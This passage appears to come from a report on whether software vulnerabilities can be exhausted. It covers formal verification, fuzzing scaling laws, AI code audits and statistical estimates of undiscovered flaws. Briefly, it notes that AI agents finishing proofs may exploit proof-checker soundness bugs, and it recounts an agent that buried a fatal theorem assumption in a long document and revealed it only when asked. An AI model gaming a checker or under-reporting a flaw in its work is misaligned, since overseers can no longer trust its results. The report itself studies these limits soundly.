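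Philipp (2026) similarly reports in *The Prover Is the Judge* that AI agents wrote and verified encryption and secure-communication software with 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable proofs by hand. Only selected parts of the software have a proof that they compute the right result. For the rest, the proof rules out run-time errors such as reading outside a table. The prover missed some defects, which Philipp had to resolve with tests and human review.

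### Flaws outside the proved part

An experiment in April 2026 tested how well a program with a proof withstands a determined search for bugs. AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in the programming and proof language Lean, and had proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how another AI agent attacked the program with more than 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

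It did find two flaws elsewhere. One was a memory error in the Lean runtime, which supports compiled Lean programs. The other was in lean-zip's archive reader, which used a size given in the file without checking it, so a malicious archive could crash the program. Nobody had proved anything about either component. The same article notes that testers of the CompCert compiler had earlier found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps.

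The hardware model can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests to compare their model with an emulator and other reference processors, and found 35 differences. For example, in the model, a disk carried out requests in the order it received them, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. The researchers corrected the model and revised the proof. A proof based on the old model would have passed every check even though the model didn't match the machines they tested.

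A proof checker is also software and can have flaws of its own. In July 2026, someone published a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences, and both Lean's checker and an independently written one accepted it. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that the error allowed a proof that 0 = 1, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers had a fix ready within a day of learning the cause.

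The forgery needed carefully constructed code, so it gives little reason to doubt proofs written in good faith. But an AI agent told to finish a proof may find such a shortcut without being asked to. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

Proof therefore greatly reduces how much code defenders have to search, but they still have to look for flaws in the unproved components, the hardware model and the checker.

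### Rules that nobody wrote down

Someone has to state a program's policy before anyone can prove that the program obeys it. Suppose Larkfile's maker specified only that the server always sends a logged-in user the folder they ask for. Version 4.0 would pass, because the faulty code does that. The proof would fail only if the specification also required the user to have permission to open the folder. A programmer who forgot that rule in the code could easily forget it in the specification too.

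Donaldson points out that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification. For instance, the main theorem about lean-zip, a compression library, would also hold for a pair of programs that left every file unchanged, because it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed a similar problem. Their agents had proved a theorem about recovering files after a power failure, but the theorem assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk each time, so it didn't cover recovery at all. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was complete.

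Writing a specification can also reveal flaws. While specifying the command that ends a program, the same researchers noticed that xv6 accepted zero as a program number, although no running program has that number. The command then marked an unused slot, and the kernel would kill whichever program later started in it. This behaviour broke none of the kernel's internal rules, but it looked clearly wrong once somebody had to describe it.

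Even a careful specification might not suit every user. The same DNS server can be secure for one operator and vulnerable for another, as Spring's example showed, so the program has no single correct list of flaws. Policies can also change after the program is finished. If a company decides that staff in one office may no longer see another office's files, software that perfectly enforces the old rule now has a flaw.

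Spending more on code scans doesn't solve this problem. An AI model can guess many unwritten rules from a program's documentation and from similar products, probably including the rule that private folders need a permission check. But when a rule depends on what the people in a particular organisation want, the model has to get it from them.

### When accepted behaviour becomes a flaw

New kinds of attack can also turn accepted behaviour into a flaw. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. Designers had used this technique since the 1990s, and most regarded the discarded work as harmless.

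In January 2018 researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, which showed that the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker's program can infer another program's secrets from these traces by measuring how long certain operations take. The attacks exposed a serious flaw in computers already in use around the world.

The flaw behind Spectre arguably existed all along, since nobody ever wanted programs to read each other's secrets. But in 2016, a search that compared each processor with its published design would not have found it, because the processors were working as intended. A search for mistakes in programs would also have missed it, because Spectre can extract secrets from programs that contain no ordinary mistake.

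The attacks didn't surprise everyone. CSIRO's *Crisis*, an article from Australia's national science agency, describes a September 2017 paper in which seL4 researchers warned that operating systems could not block timing channels until manufacturers specified how their processors behave over time. seL4's confidentiality proof leaves the same gap open. The seL4 team had at least stated the gap openly, so researchers knew where to work next. One of them was already developing a way to keep groups of programs from affecting each other's timing.

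### Which part is a theorem

Only a narrow part of the infeasibility claim is a theorem, namely that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program and every policy, whether the program has a flaw. This doesn't limit what people can prove about a particular program. Defenders can often avoid the problem by writing programs in a form that makes them easy to prove safe and rejecting any that their tools can't prove safe, even if some of those are harmless. Spring also suggests using simpler languages for the code that reads input, so that more questions about it become decidable.

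The remaining obstacles are practical, and AI is quickly reducing some of them. The xv6 proof cost under $3,000 in AI subscriptions for 6,657 lines, or at most about 45 cents a line. At that rate, a proof for a pickup truck with 150 million lines of code would cost about $68 million. A large manufacturer could pay that, but the real cost would probably be much higher, because the figure leaves out expert time and the parts of a large system interact in more ways.

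Writing specifications may become the harder problem. For much old software, nobody wrote down the rules it was meant to follow, and the people who knew them have left. Defenders also can't specify protection against a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Most existing software will therefore probably lack a full proof for some time, and its defenders will have to keep searching it for flaws.

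## Why each further flaw costs more to find

A search of unproved code usually finds many flaws at first, then fewer and fewer. Researchers have measured this decline most closely in fuzzing. In *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) call fuzzing highly popular because it is simple, is easy to deploy and has found many real vulnerabilities. With any fixed fuzzing method, finding one more flaw tends to require multiplying the number of machines, so adding machines alone is a very expensive way to find the last flaws. A better method can make some of those flaws easy to find.

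### How fuzzing works

The simplest fuzzers choose their inputs entirely at random. In a talk on fuzzing, Böhme (2023) describes a program that reads four characters and crashes only if they are "bad!". Each character has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. Random guessing takes about that many attempts on average to trigger the crash.

Most modern fuzzers also measure code coverage, the share of the code that has run. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a collection of sample inputs and repeats four steps:

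1. Pick an input from the collection.
2. Change it at random, for example by replacing one character.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which code runs.
4. Report the input if the program crashes. Add it to the collection if it reached new code, and otherwise discard it.

Böhme's program checks its four characters one at a time, so each correct character leads to new code. To get the first one right, the fuzzer has to pick the right position (1 chance in 4) and the letter b (1 in 256), which takes an average of 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. The collection then holds two inputs, and only the newer one brings the fuzzer closer to the crash, so the next character takes 2,048 attempts. The last two take 3,072 and 4,096, for a total of 10,240 attempts instead of 4.3 billion.

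### Flaws that cause no crash

A fuzzer reports only problems it can detect automatically, which are usually crashes. Testers can add sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program when it misuses memory, even if it would otherwise have kept running. But Larkfile's missing permission check causes neither a crash nor a memory error, so a fuzzer could run the faulty code a billion times without reporting the flaw.

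Such flaws are common in some kinds of software. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of AI model and supporting software on a gateway program that passes requests to AI models. The combinations together found 265 security flaws. The largest groups were ways around the program's policies (68) and ways to make the server contact an address of the attacker's choice (55). Another 29 involved passwords and other secrets, and 25 were failures to check identity or permission. None of these normally causes a crash. The proportions would be different in a program written in C, where memory errors are more common.

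A fuzzer can also run faulty code without triggering a crash. A line that divides by a number, for example, fails only when that number is zero. High code coverage therefore doesn't guarantee high flaw coverage, the share of all existing flaws that a search has found. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) found that code coverage hadn't changed in about a fifth of the fuzzing sessions that found a bug.

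### A formula for the number of flaws found

A short formula gives the number of flaws that random testing should find:

S(n) = sum over all flaws of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here n is the number of inputs and pᵢ is the chance that a single input triggers flaw i. The chance that all n inputs miss the flaw is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one input triggers it. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of flaws found. The model comes from Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which borrowed methods ecologists use to predict how many more species they would find with further sampling.

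Suppose a program has six flaws, each ten times harder to trigger than the one before. The table shows the chance of finding each flaw as a rounded percentage.

| Chance that one input triggers the flaw | 1 million inputs | 10 million inputs | 100 million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 63% | 100% |
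| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Expected number of flaws found | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

The first million inputs find 2.7 flaws. The next 9 million find one more, and the 90 million after that find one more again.

The number of inputs needed to find each further flaw rises this steeply because the flaws differ so much in difficulty. If each input had a 1 in a million chance of finding each of the six, a million inputs would find 3.8 of them on average, and ten million would find almost all. The rise does end, because ten billion inputs would almost certainly find all six flaws in the table. But a real searcher has no such table, so after a long time without a find, the remaining flaws may be very rare or there may be none, and only a statistical estimate can help tell which.

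### What Böhme and Falk measured

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested almost 300 open-source programs to see how the number of finds grows with computing power. Most came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and 25 came from a Google test suite in which every program has a known vulnerability. The researchers used two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, for a total of more than four years of processor time. They derived three empirical laws:

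1. In a fixed time, each doubling of the number of machines finds about the same number of additional flaws, or fewer.
2. Finding the same flaws in half the time takes twice as many machines.
3. The chance of finding one particular flaw grows roughly in proportion to the number of machines until a find becomes likely, and then levels off near 100%.

The evidence for the law about additional flaws is fairly strong within the range tested. A straight line relating the number of finds to the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for known vulnerabilities and for programs that crashed. For the known vulnerabilities, that range was at most a 256-fold increase in machines. In longer tests of six other programs, returns often fell even faster. For the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than eight. The XML library libxml2 was an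 exception, because its coverage jumped unexpectedly late in the search.

Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines. They ran each fuzzer once per test and then divided the recorded times by the number of machines, so a flaw found after eight hours on one machine counted as found after one hour on eight. Their method therefore guarantees the law about finding the same flaws faster. For example, they report that 512 machines cut the time to crash 166 programs from almost six hours to under a minute, but that follows automatically from dividing every time by 512.

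Real machines have to share what they find. In a separate test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share inputs did little better than 32 fuzzers with no coverage guidance. With good sharing, parallel fuzzers can speed up by more than the number of machines added. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports this result and suggests that it might threaten the laws. The result mainly challenges the claim that twice the speed takes twice the machines, because a faster search still has to deal with the rarest flaws.

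The six-flaw example shows why finding known flaws again takes so much less computing than finding new ones. Suppose one machine tries a million inputs a day. Ten machines would find the same 2.7 flaws in less than two and a half hours, but only one more in a whole day. An attacker can therefore quickly find anything that defenders found by fuzzing and left unfixed.

### An attacker with more machines

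Böhme and Falk apply this to security with a hypothetical case. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and stops finding new flaws. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five more critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker runs the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines, a hundred times as many as Google. Böhme and Falk expect this attacker to find at most five further flaws.

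This is encouraging for defenders, because rising costs also slow down attackers. But Böhme and Falk also estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, would have a chance of about 15% or less of finding a flaw. That figure seems too low. If a hundredfold increase finds five flaws, their own law gives this number for a doubling:

5 × log 2 / log 100 ≈ 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 expected flaws

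The 15% appears to leave out the multiplication by five. If each find is independent, an average of 0.75 flaws means at least a 53% chance of finding one or more. The law allows for fewer finds, but nothing in the example lowers the chance to 15%.

Even 0.75 may be too low, because it assumes the attacker repeats Google's search and then does as much again. A real attacker would generate different random inputs, so the two together would try three times as many inputs as Google alone. The attacker should then find about 5 × log 3 / log 100 ≈ 1.2 flaws that Google missed. By the same calculation, an attacker with as many machines as Google would find 0.75, and one with a tenth as many would find 0.1, so having more machines than the attacker lowers a defender's risk but doesn't remove it.

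### Better methods make hard flaws easier

The chance pᵢ depends on both the flaw and the search method. In Böhme's four-character example, coverage guidance cut the number of attempts by a factor of about 400,000 without extra machines. The three laws describe a fixed random method, so they don't predict what happens when someone invents a better one.

When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers about their results, several made this point. One, Cornelius Aschermann, replied that "better mutators and feedback can reduce the cost by orders of magnitude". For instance, a fuzzer that uses the rules of a file format wastes fewer attempts on files that the program rejects at once. If a new method raised the chance of finding the hardest flaw in the table from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000, that flaw would become as easy to find as the easiest one.

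AI can improve a search by working out conditions that should always hold in a program and checking whether they do. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a system that does this. With Anthropic's Claude, the system found 36% to 41% of its vulnerabilities through broken conditions, while fuzzing alone found only a few fairly shallow ones. A broken condition can also reveal a flaw that would not have caused a crash. The method worked less well with a DeepSeek model, which had trouble staying on task while setting and refining the conditions.

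Choosing where to search also reduces the fuzzing needed to find each vulnerability. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several strategies for allocating fuzzing sessions. The most efficient needed about 92 sessions per vulnerability found, while others needed about 180.

These gains eventually end because every search method rarely or never finds certain vulnerabilities. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) concludes that scaling up a search is worthwhile only while the method is inventive enough to keep finding new vulnerabilities at a good rate. Attackers can also adopt a better method once they have access to it.

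### Fuzzing code that keeps changing

Böhme and Falk tested fixed versions of programs, but most important software changes all the time. Shirai and colleagues examined 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects in OSS-Fuzz, which usually fuzzes each project once a day. The first session found a bug in almost 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The share had fallen to 4.9% by the 26th session, and it then stayed near 2.2% for thousands of sessions.

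The early fall fits the idea that fuzzing finds the easy flaws first. New code probably explains much of the steady rate that follows. Shirai and colleagues cite earlier research in which recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) likewise notes diminishing returns within a single long fuzzing run but, after an initial burst, a constant rate of new bugs over a project's lifetime. At one session a day, a rate of 2.2% means that about eight sessions a year find a bug in an average project.

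Shirai and colleagues also found that median code coverage grew roughly linearly with the number of fuzzing sessions, while earlier studies of single long runs had found logarithmic growth. This is weak evidence that continuous fuzzing avoids diminishing returns, because within individual projects the correlation between coverage and the number of sessions was typically close to zero. In the encryption library Mbed TLS, the share of code covered fell because the codebase grew while the amount the fuzzer reached stayed nearly constant.

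The recent research therefore refines the 2020 laws more than it contradicts them. Returns still diminish on code that doesn't change, but programmers introduce new flaws as they change a project, and some of those are easy to find. Defenders get the most from fuzzing software that nobody has fuzzed before, and they have to keep fuzzing it for as long as programmers change it.

### How AI code review scales

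No one has established a comparable law for AI models that read code, and the measurements so far disagree. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models the compiled code of 12 Windows components and asked them to find as many flaws as they could. Each model could write up to 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) per component. The table shows the total number of new flaws three of the models found across all 12 components with each successive million tokens.

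| Model | First million | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |

If the number of flaws found grew with the logarithm of effort, as in fuzzing, the third million tokens would yield a little under 60% as many flaws as the second. Grok and DeepSeek found far fewer than that, and Sol found almost twice as many. Grok's search cost $4,120. If each million tokens cost the same, each flaw found in the first million cost about $76, and the single flaw found in the last million cost about $1,400. Each model searched each component only once in this comparison, so chance may explain some of the differences. The test also counted only flaws that crash Windows.

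As with fuzzing, examining the faulty code isn't enough to find the flaw. In 77 of the 110 cases where a model found a previously unknown flaw, another model had already looked at the same function and never reported a flaw there. Sol also found 67% fewer flaws without a disassembler, a tool that turns compiled code into readable instructions.

The largest set of measurements comes from Cantina, a company that sells AI audits. Its *What we learned hunting for bugs in over 1500 codebases with AI* covers 1,610 runs, in which the number of findings grew in proportion to computing raised to the power 0.54. Cantina says that doubling the computing adds about 40% more findings, although an exponent of 0.54 gives 45%. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in computing would find about 12 times as much. Findings grew far faster with computing than they do in fuzzing, but they had passed only an automated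 check, and many were of low severity. Among the longer audits, 24% had reached a clear ceiling and 74% were still rising.

Repeating the same AI scan brings smaller and smaller gains. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten scans of the image library Pillow with identical settings. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws, but only 56 appeared in all ten. On average, a second scan added 32 suspected flaws and a third added 18.

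Switching models often helps more than rerunning the same one. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 vulnerabilities that AI had already found, and told each model which files to examine. Four runs of the best model found 65 for $128, while twelve runs divided among three cheaper models found 70 for $66. Galea Curmi and Wilde also found that no model was enough by itself, since the best one detected only 160 of the 265 flaws in two runs.

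The formula for S(n) only roughly fits repeated AI scans. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* ran 50 models ten times each on 50 known vulnerabilities, and the results varied more than they would if every run had the same independent chance of success. The benchmark included only vulnerabilities that models sometimes find and sometimes miss, so it can't show how much repetition would help with a flaw a model never recognises.

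More effort has helped least with flaws in a program's business logic, the rules about who may do what and when. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) gave several AI systems a larger budget for ten such tasks. Only eight attempts succeeded, five of them within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5, and seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. The systems searched more deeply but still didn't work out which user, object and sequence of events would break the rule.

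## How defenders estimate the flaws they have not found

When a search stops finding flaws, it may have found them all, or it may be unable to find the rest. The people who certify medical devices face this uncertainty whenever a fuzzer finds nothing. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer checks these devices for flaws that an attacker could use over a network. The certification rules didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable, so each security researcher decided from experience when to stop.

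Statistical methods can replace some of this guesswork, but each one depends on conditions that real searches often break.

### Counting what has appeared only once

The time since the last find is a poor guide to how much remains to be found. In *STADS*, Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and counted the different paths the inputs took through the code. After 12 hours, AFL had gone 18 minutes without a new path. After 24 hours, it had found one only 31 seconds earlier, although new paths had become about nine times rarer.

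The Good-Turing estimate is much steadier:

chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far, and f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. If any one of these inputs had come last, it would have been a discovery only if no other input had taken the same path. This is true of a fraction f₁ / n of the inputs, so the next input should be about as likely to be a discovery.

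A related formula, f₁² / (2f₂), estimates how many paths the fuzzer could still find, where f₂ is the number of paths that exactly two inputs have taken. The table shows both estimates for libjpeg-turbo.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried (n) | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen once (f₁) | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice (f₂) | 70 | 42 |
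| Chance that the next input shows a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Estimated paths still unseen | 1,427 | 107 |

After 24 hours, no input had crashed the program. A first crash would have counted as something new, so the estimated chance that the next input would cause a crash was at most 1 in 1.3 million. That is weak reassurance, because AFL tried about that many inputs every 15 minutes. The estimate also doesn't give the number of flaws, since the same chance could come from one flaw or from a thousand flaws that are each a thousand times harder to trigger.

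The estimate of unseen paths was too low. After a day it implied a total of about 5,200 paths, but by the end of the week AFL had found 5,392. The formulas assume that every input is a random draw from the same source, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer builds new inputs from its earlier successes and can suddenly reach new code. Ten minutes into the test, a forecast was that AFL would have run 71.7% of program statements by the 15-minute mark, but it had run 83.3%. Böhme still found the estimates reasonably accurate in tests on six programs, and they improved as the fuzzer ran longer.

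Even with a longer run, the estimates cover only inputs that this particular fuzzer can generate from its starting files and flaws that the test can recognise. Böhme notes that a fuzzer may not recognise a flaw that lets a user gain extra privileges.

### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then making a second catch. If half of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contains about half of all the fish. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for two searches of one program:

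estimated total = a × b / m

Defenders can estimate the total number of flaws from two searches by multiplying the numbers each search found and dividing by the number both found. If one team finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are the same, the estimate is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The teams have found 80 different flaws, so about 20 remain.

This works only if the second team is no more likely to find a flaw that the first team found than to find any other flaw. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. The table shows the effect for a program with 200 flaws, half easy and half hard.

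| What each search finds | a | b | m | Estimated total | Estimated flaws left | Actual flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of all flaws | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 80% of the easy flaws, 10% of the hard ones | 90 | 90 | 65 | 125 | 10 | 85 |
| 80% of the easy flaws, none of the hard ones | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 | 4 | 104 |

In the last case, the defenders would think they had nearly finished, with more than half of the flaws still in the program.

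The repeated AI scans of the image library Pillow show the same error on a smaller scale. Each scan reported about 136 suspected flaws, and a second scan added 32 on average, so two scans had about 104 in common. The formula gives a total of 136 × 136 / 104 ≈ 178, but a third scan added another 18, bringing the number reported to 186.

Searches can also overlap too little. If two teams agree to search different halves of a program, they will find no flaws in common, and the formula would require dividing by zero. Attackers who deliberately fuzz code that nobody else fuzzes would also make the estimated total too high.

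Spring rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing because the two searches aren't independent and because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. Even if two crashes count as one flaw whenever a single repair fixes both, people can disagree about whether changes to several lines are one repair or two. Such disagreements can double the estimate. If one search finds 60 flaws and the other finds 50, a strict reviewer who accepts only 20 matches gets a total of 150, while a lenient one who accepts 40 gets 75.

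Spring concludes that fuzzing provides almost no evidence about the flaws that remain. That seems too strong when two teams have searched the same code and counted flaws the same way. Blind spots the teams share then make their estimate of the remaining flaws too low, so a high estimate is a credible warning, though a low one doesn't justify ending the search.

### Testing a search on known flaws

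Defenders can also test a search on a program with known flaws, which they planted or other people found earlier. The detection rate is the share of these flaws that the search finds. If testers plant 20 flaws and the search finds 15, the rate is 75%. If the search also finds 30 real flaws, the estimated total of real flaws is 30 / 0.75 = 40, which leaves ten still to be found. This estimate assumes that the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones.

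The largest test of this kind was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven AI systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source programs such as curl and Wireshark. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models. The scored programs contained 63 flaws. The organisers wrote most of these by hand, basing them on older flaws, so that the AI models couldn't have learned the answers in training. DARPA announced that the systems together found 54.

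Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (May 2026) reported results for MDASH, a system that combines several AI models and more than 100 specialised agents. Some agents look for flaws, others argue for and against each suspected flaw, and others try to build an input that proves the flaw exists.

| Test | Known flaws | Found |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, seven systems together | 63 | 54 (86%) |
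| MDASH on a sample driver with planted flaws | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| MDASH on an old version of clfs.sys, a Windows logging component | 28 | 27 (96%) |
| MDASH on an old version of tcpip.sys, a Windows networking component | 7 | 7 (100%) |

These scores are impressive, and MDASH raised no false alarms on the sample driver. Microsoft also reports a score of 88.45% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 real flaws. In that benchmark, the system is given a description of each flaw and must produce an input that triggers it, so the score doesn't measure how well the system searches for flaws.

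None of the scores measures what share of the flaws in ordinary software the systems would find, partly because the tests favour flaws that the systems can find. In the AI Cyber Challenge, 30 of the 63 flaws were in a recent change that the organisers pointed out to the systems, and the changes with planted flaws were at most 1,407 lines long. Systems had to prove each discovery with an input that made the program visibly misbehave, for example by crashing. Zhang and colleagues note that the organisers did not score five projects because those projects lacked harnesses, the small programs that feed test inputs to the code. Microsoft uses its sample driver to interview security researchers, so a good candidate can presumably find many of its flaws.

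The numbers are also small. A system that catches only 87% of such flaws would still find all 21 about one time in 20, and one that catches only 65% would find seven out of seven about as often.

A further weakness of a list of old flaws is that it includes only flaws that somebody has already found. MDASH found all seven flaws that Microsoft had confirmed in tcpip.sys over five years. Microsoft's engineers also used it to find ten new flaws in the same component, which the company listed in May 2026. A tool that found the seven old flaws and none of the ten new ones would also have scored 100% on the list.

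A tool's developers may also have fitted it to the flaws in the test. Microsoft built MDASH's agents by studying past flaws and their patches, and wrote an add-on that can build the log files needed to trigger flaws in clfs.sys. The company credits the add-on for part of the 96% score, so MDASH may do less well on components without such an add-on. Microsoft cautions that the score doesn't predict how many future flaws in clfs.sys MDASH will find.

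Tests with planted flaws are most informative when a tool fails. If it misses half of the planted permission errors, defenders know not to rely on it to find that kind of flaw. A tool that finds all of them may still miss kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

### Watching the rate of finds fall

If searching uses up a limited stock of flaws, finds should become rarer over time. In the simplest model, people always find the same share of the remaining flaws each year, so the rate of finds falls exponentially:

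finds per year = N × b × e^(−bt)

N is the number of flaws at the start, t is the time in years, and b sets how quickly people find the flaws. For example, if people find 40 flaws in the first year, 20 in the second and 10 in the third, the total should be 80, with 10 still to find. But the same pattern would appear if people spent half as much time searching each year as the year before.

Rescorla looked for such a fall in a US government index of public flaws in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). Regression tests showed no statistically significant decline for any of the four operating systems studied, which were Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

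Rescorla also fitted a curve to all 1,391 usable flaws, which made depletion look faster than it was because recent programs couldn't yet have old flaws. Even so, he estimated that finding half of the flaws takes years, giving the figure as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another, while his exponential curve implies 2.8. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, in which case fixing flaws would hardly reduce the supply.

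Two years later Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, reached a different conclusion with better data. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and traced each flaw through the source code to the version that introduced it. They concentrated on flaws already present in version 2.3, released in May 1998. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second half. One of the seven statistical models they tried fitted the data well. It estimated that the 87 flaws found were 67.6% of the original total, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

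*Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (Ozment, 2007) later weakened this result by extending the data to eight years. It counted 58 discoveries in the first half and 39 in the second. The decline shrank from 52% to 33% and was no longer statistically significant.

The new analysis also found that some discoveries were not independent, although both earlier studies had assumed they were. When someone invents a tool or recognises a new type of flaw, others use it to look for similar flaws, and many reports arrive together. For instance, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries between August and October 2004. Such bursts make it hard to distinguish a real decline from chance.

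The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A slow decline in the rate of discovery could easily go unnoticed in Rescorla's data, which included only 39 flaws for FreeBSD and often misidentified the version where a flaw first appeared. Flaws in OpenBSD probably did become harder to find, but its developers are unusually careful, so it is a poor guide to other software.

None of these researchers knew how many people were searching, how skilled they were or how long they spent. This matters because, as Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics*, the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More flaws may have drawn in more people, or more people may have fixed more flaws, and no one can tell which from the rate of fixes alone.

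AI has since changed how much searching is done, by far more than any of these studies had to account for. Nearly all the flaws that Palo Alto Networks found in its 2026 scan of open-source projects were missing from the public record. A project with few public reports before that scan could have had few flaws or few people looking for them.

### How long flaws survive in code

If flaws typically last for years before anyone finds them, recent code probably contains many undiscovered ones. Ozment and Schechter found that half of the reported flaws in OpenBSD's starting version had lasted at least 2.6 years after its release. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended this work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. They measured each flaw's lifetime from the release that introduced it to the release of the patch.

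| | OpenBSD, 1998–2020 | Firefox, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 263 | 1,630 |
| Half lasted longer than | 477 days | 308 days |
| A quarter lasted longer than | 3.2 years | 2.0 years |
| A tenth lasted longer than | 7.3 years | 4.2 years |

These lifetimes are uncertain because the researchers had to infer when each flaw began. They looked up when programmers had last changed each line that the patch altered, and used the most recent date. One OpenBSD patch deleted a 64-line function in which 63 lines dated from version 6.2 and one from version 4.5, about eight and a half years earlier. Many flaws may be older than the table shows, because the most recent and earliest dates agreed for only 38% of the OpenBSD flaws and 44% of the Firefox flaws.

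The figures also leave out every flaw that nobody had found by 2020. Suppose programmers introduce ten flaws in 2018, and people find five within a year and the other five after ten years. A study that ends in 2020 would include only the first five, so its estimate of how long flaws last would be less than a year.

This problem can make software seem to improve when it hasn't. In OpenBSD, the median lifetime of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, fell from 1,073 days for those introduced before 2011 to 603 days for later ones. Better tools may explain some of the fall, but the study ended in 2020, so a flaw introduced in 2015 could not have a recorded lifetime of more than about five years.

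Shi and colleagues conclude that both programs became more secure over time as developers removed old flaws, but that newly written code did not reliably improve. They caution that the latest versions may look more secure than they are, because people will keep finding flaws in them.

### What a search with no finds shows

Suppose Larkfile's maker had tried all these methods in 2025. A long fuzzing run shows almost no new paths. Two AI scans that lack the rules for who may open which folder find nearly the same memory errors, so capture-recapture suggests that few flaws remain. Both scans also find every memory error that the testers planted, and customers report fewer flaws each year. These results are all reassuring, but the missing permission check is still there. None of the searches can detect it, so it does not affect any of the estimates.

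A better method can overturn an estimate even if the program has not changed. Ozment warns that a new type of flaw or detection tool can quickly make such estimates obsolete. A low estimate is most useful when it comes with a description of which code the search reached, which tools it used, how long it ran and which kinds of flaw it could detect. For a medical device, a certificate could then record that a month of fuzzing found no memory errors in the network code, which is a much narrower claim than that the device has no flaws.

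## What AI models have found in code that was already searched

Skilled people had already searched Firefox, the operating system OpenBSD, the video library FFmpeg and the file-transfer program curl for many years, so all four are good places to test whether flaws run out. In 2026 AI models still found hundreds of new flaws in them. By November other models and tools had searched some of the same code again, and their results give early evidence about whether fewer new flaws are turning up.

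### How an AI code search works

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the procedure that Anthropic's researchers used:

1. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection.
2. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5.
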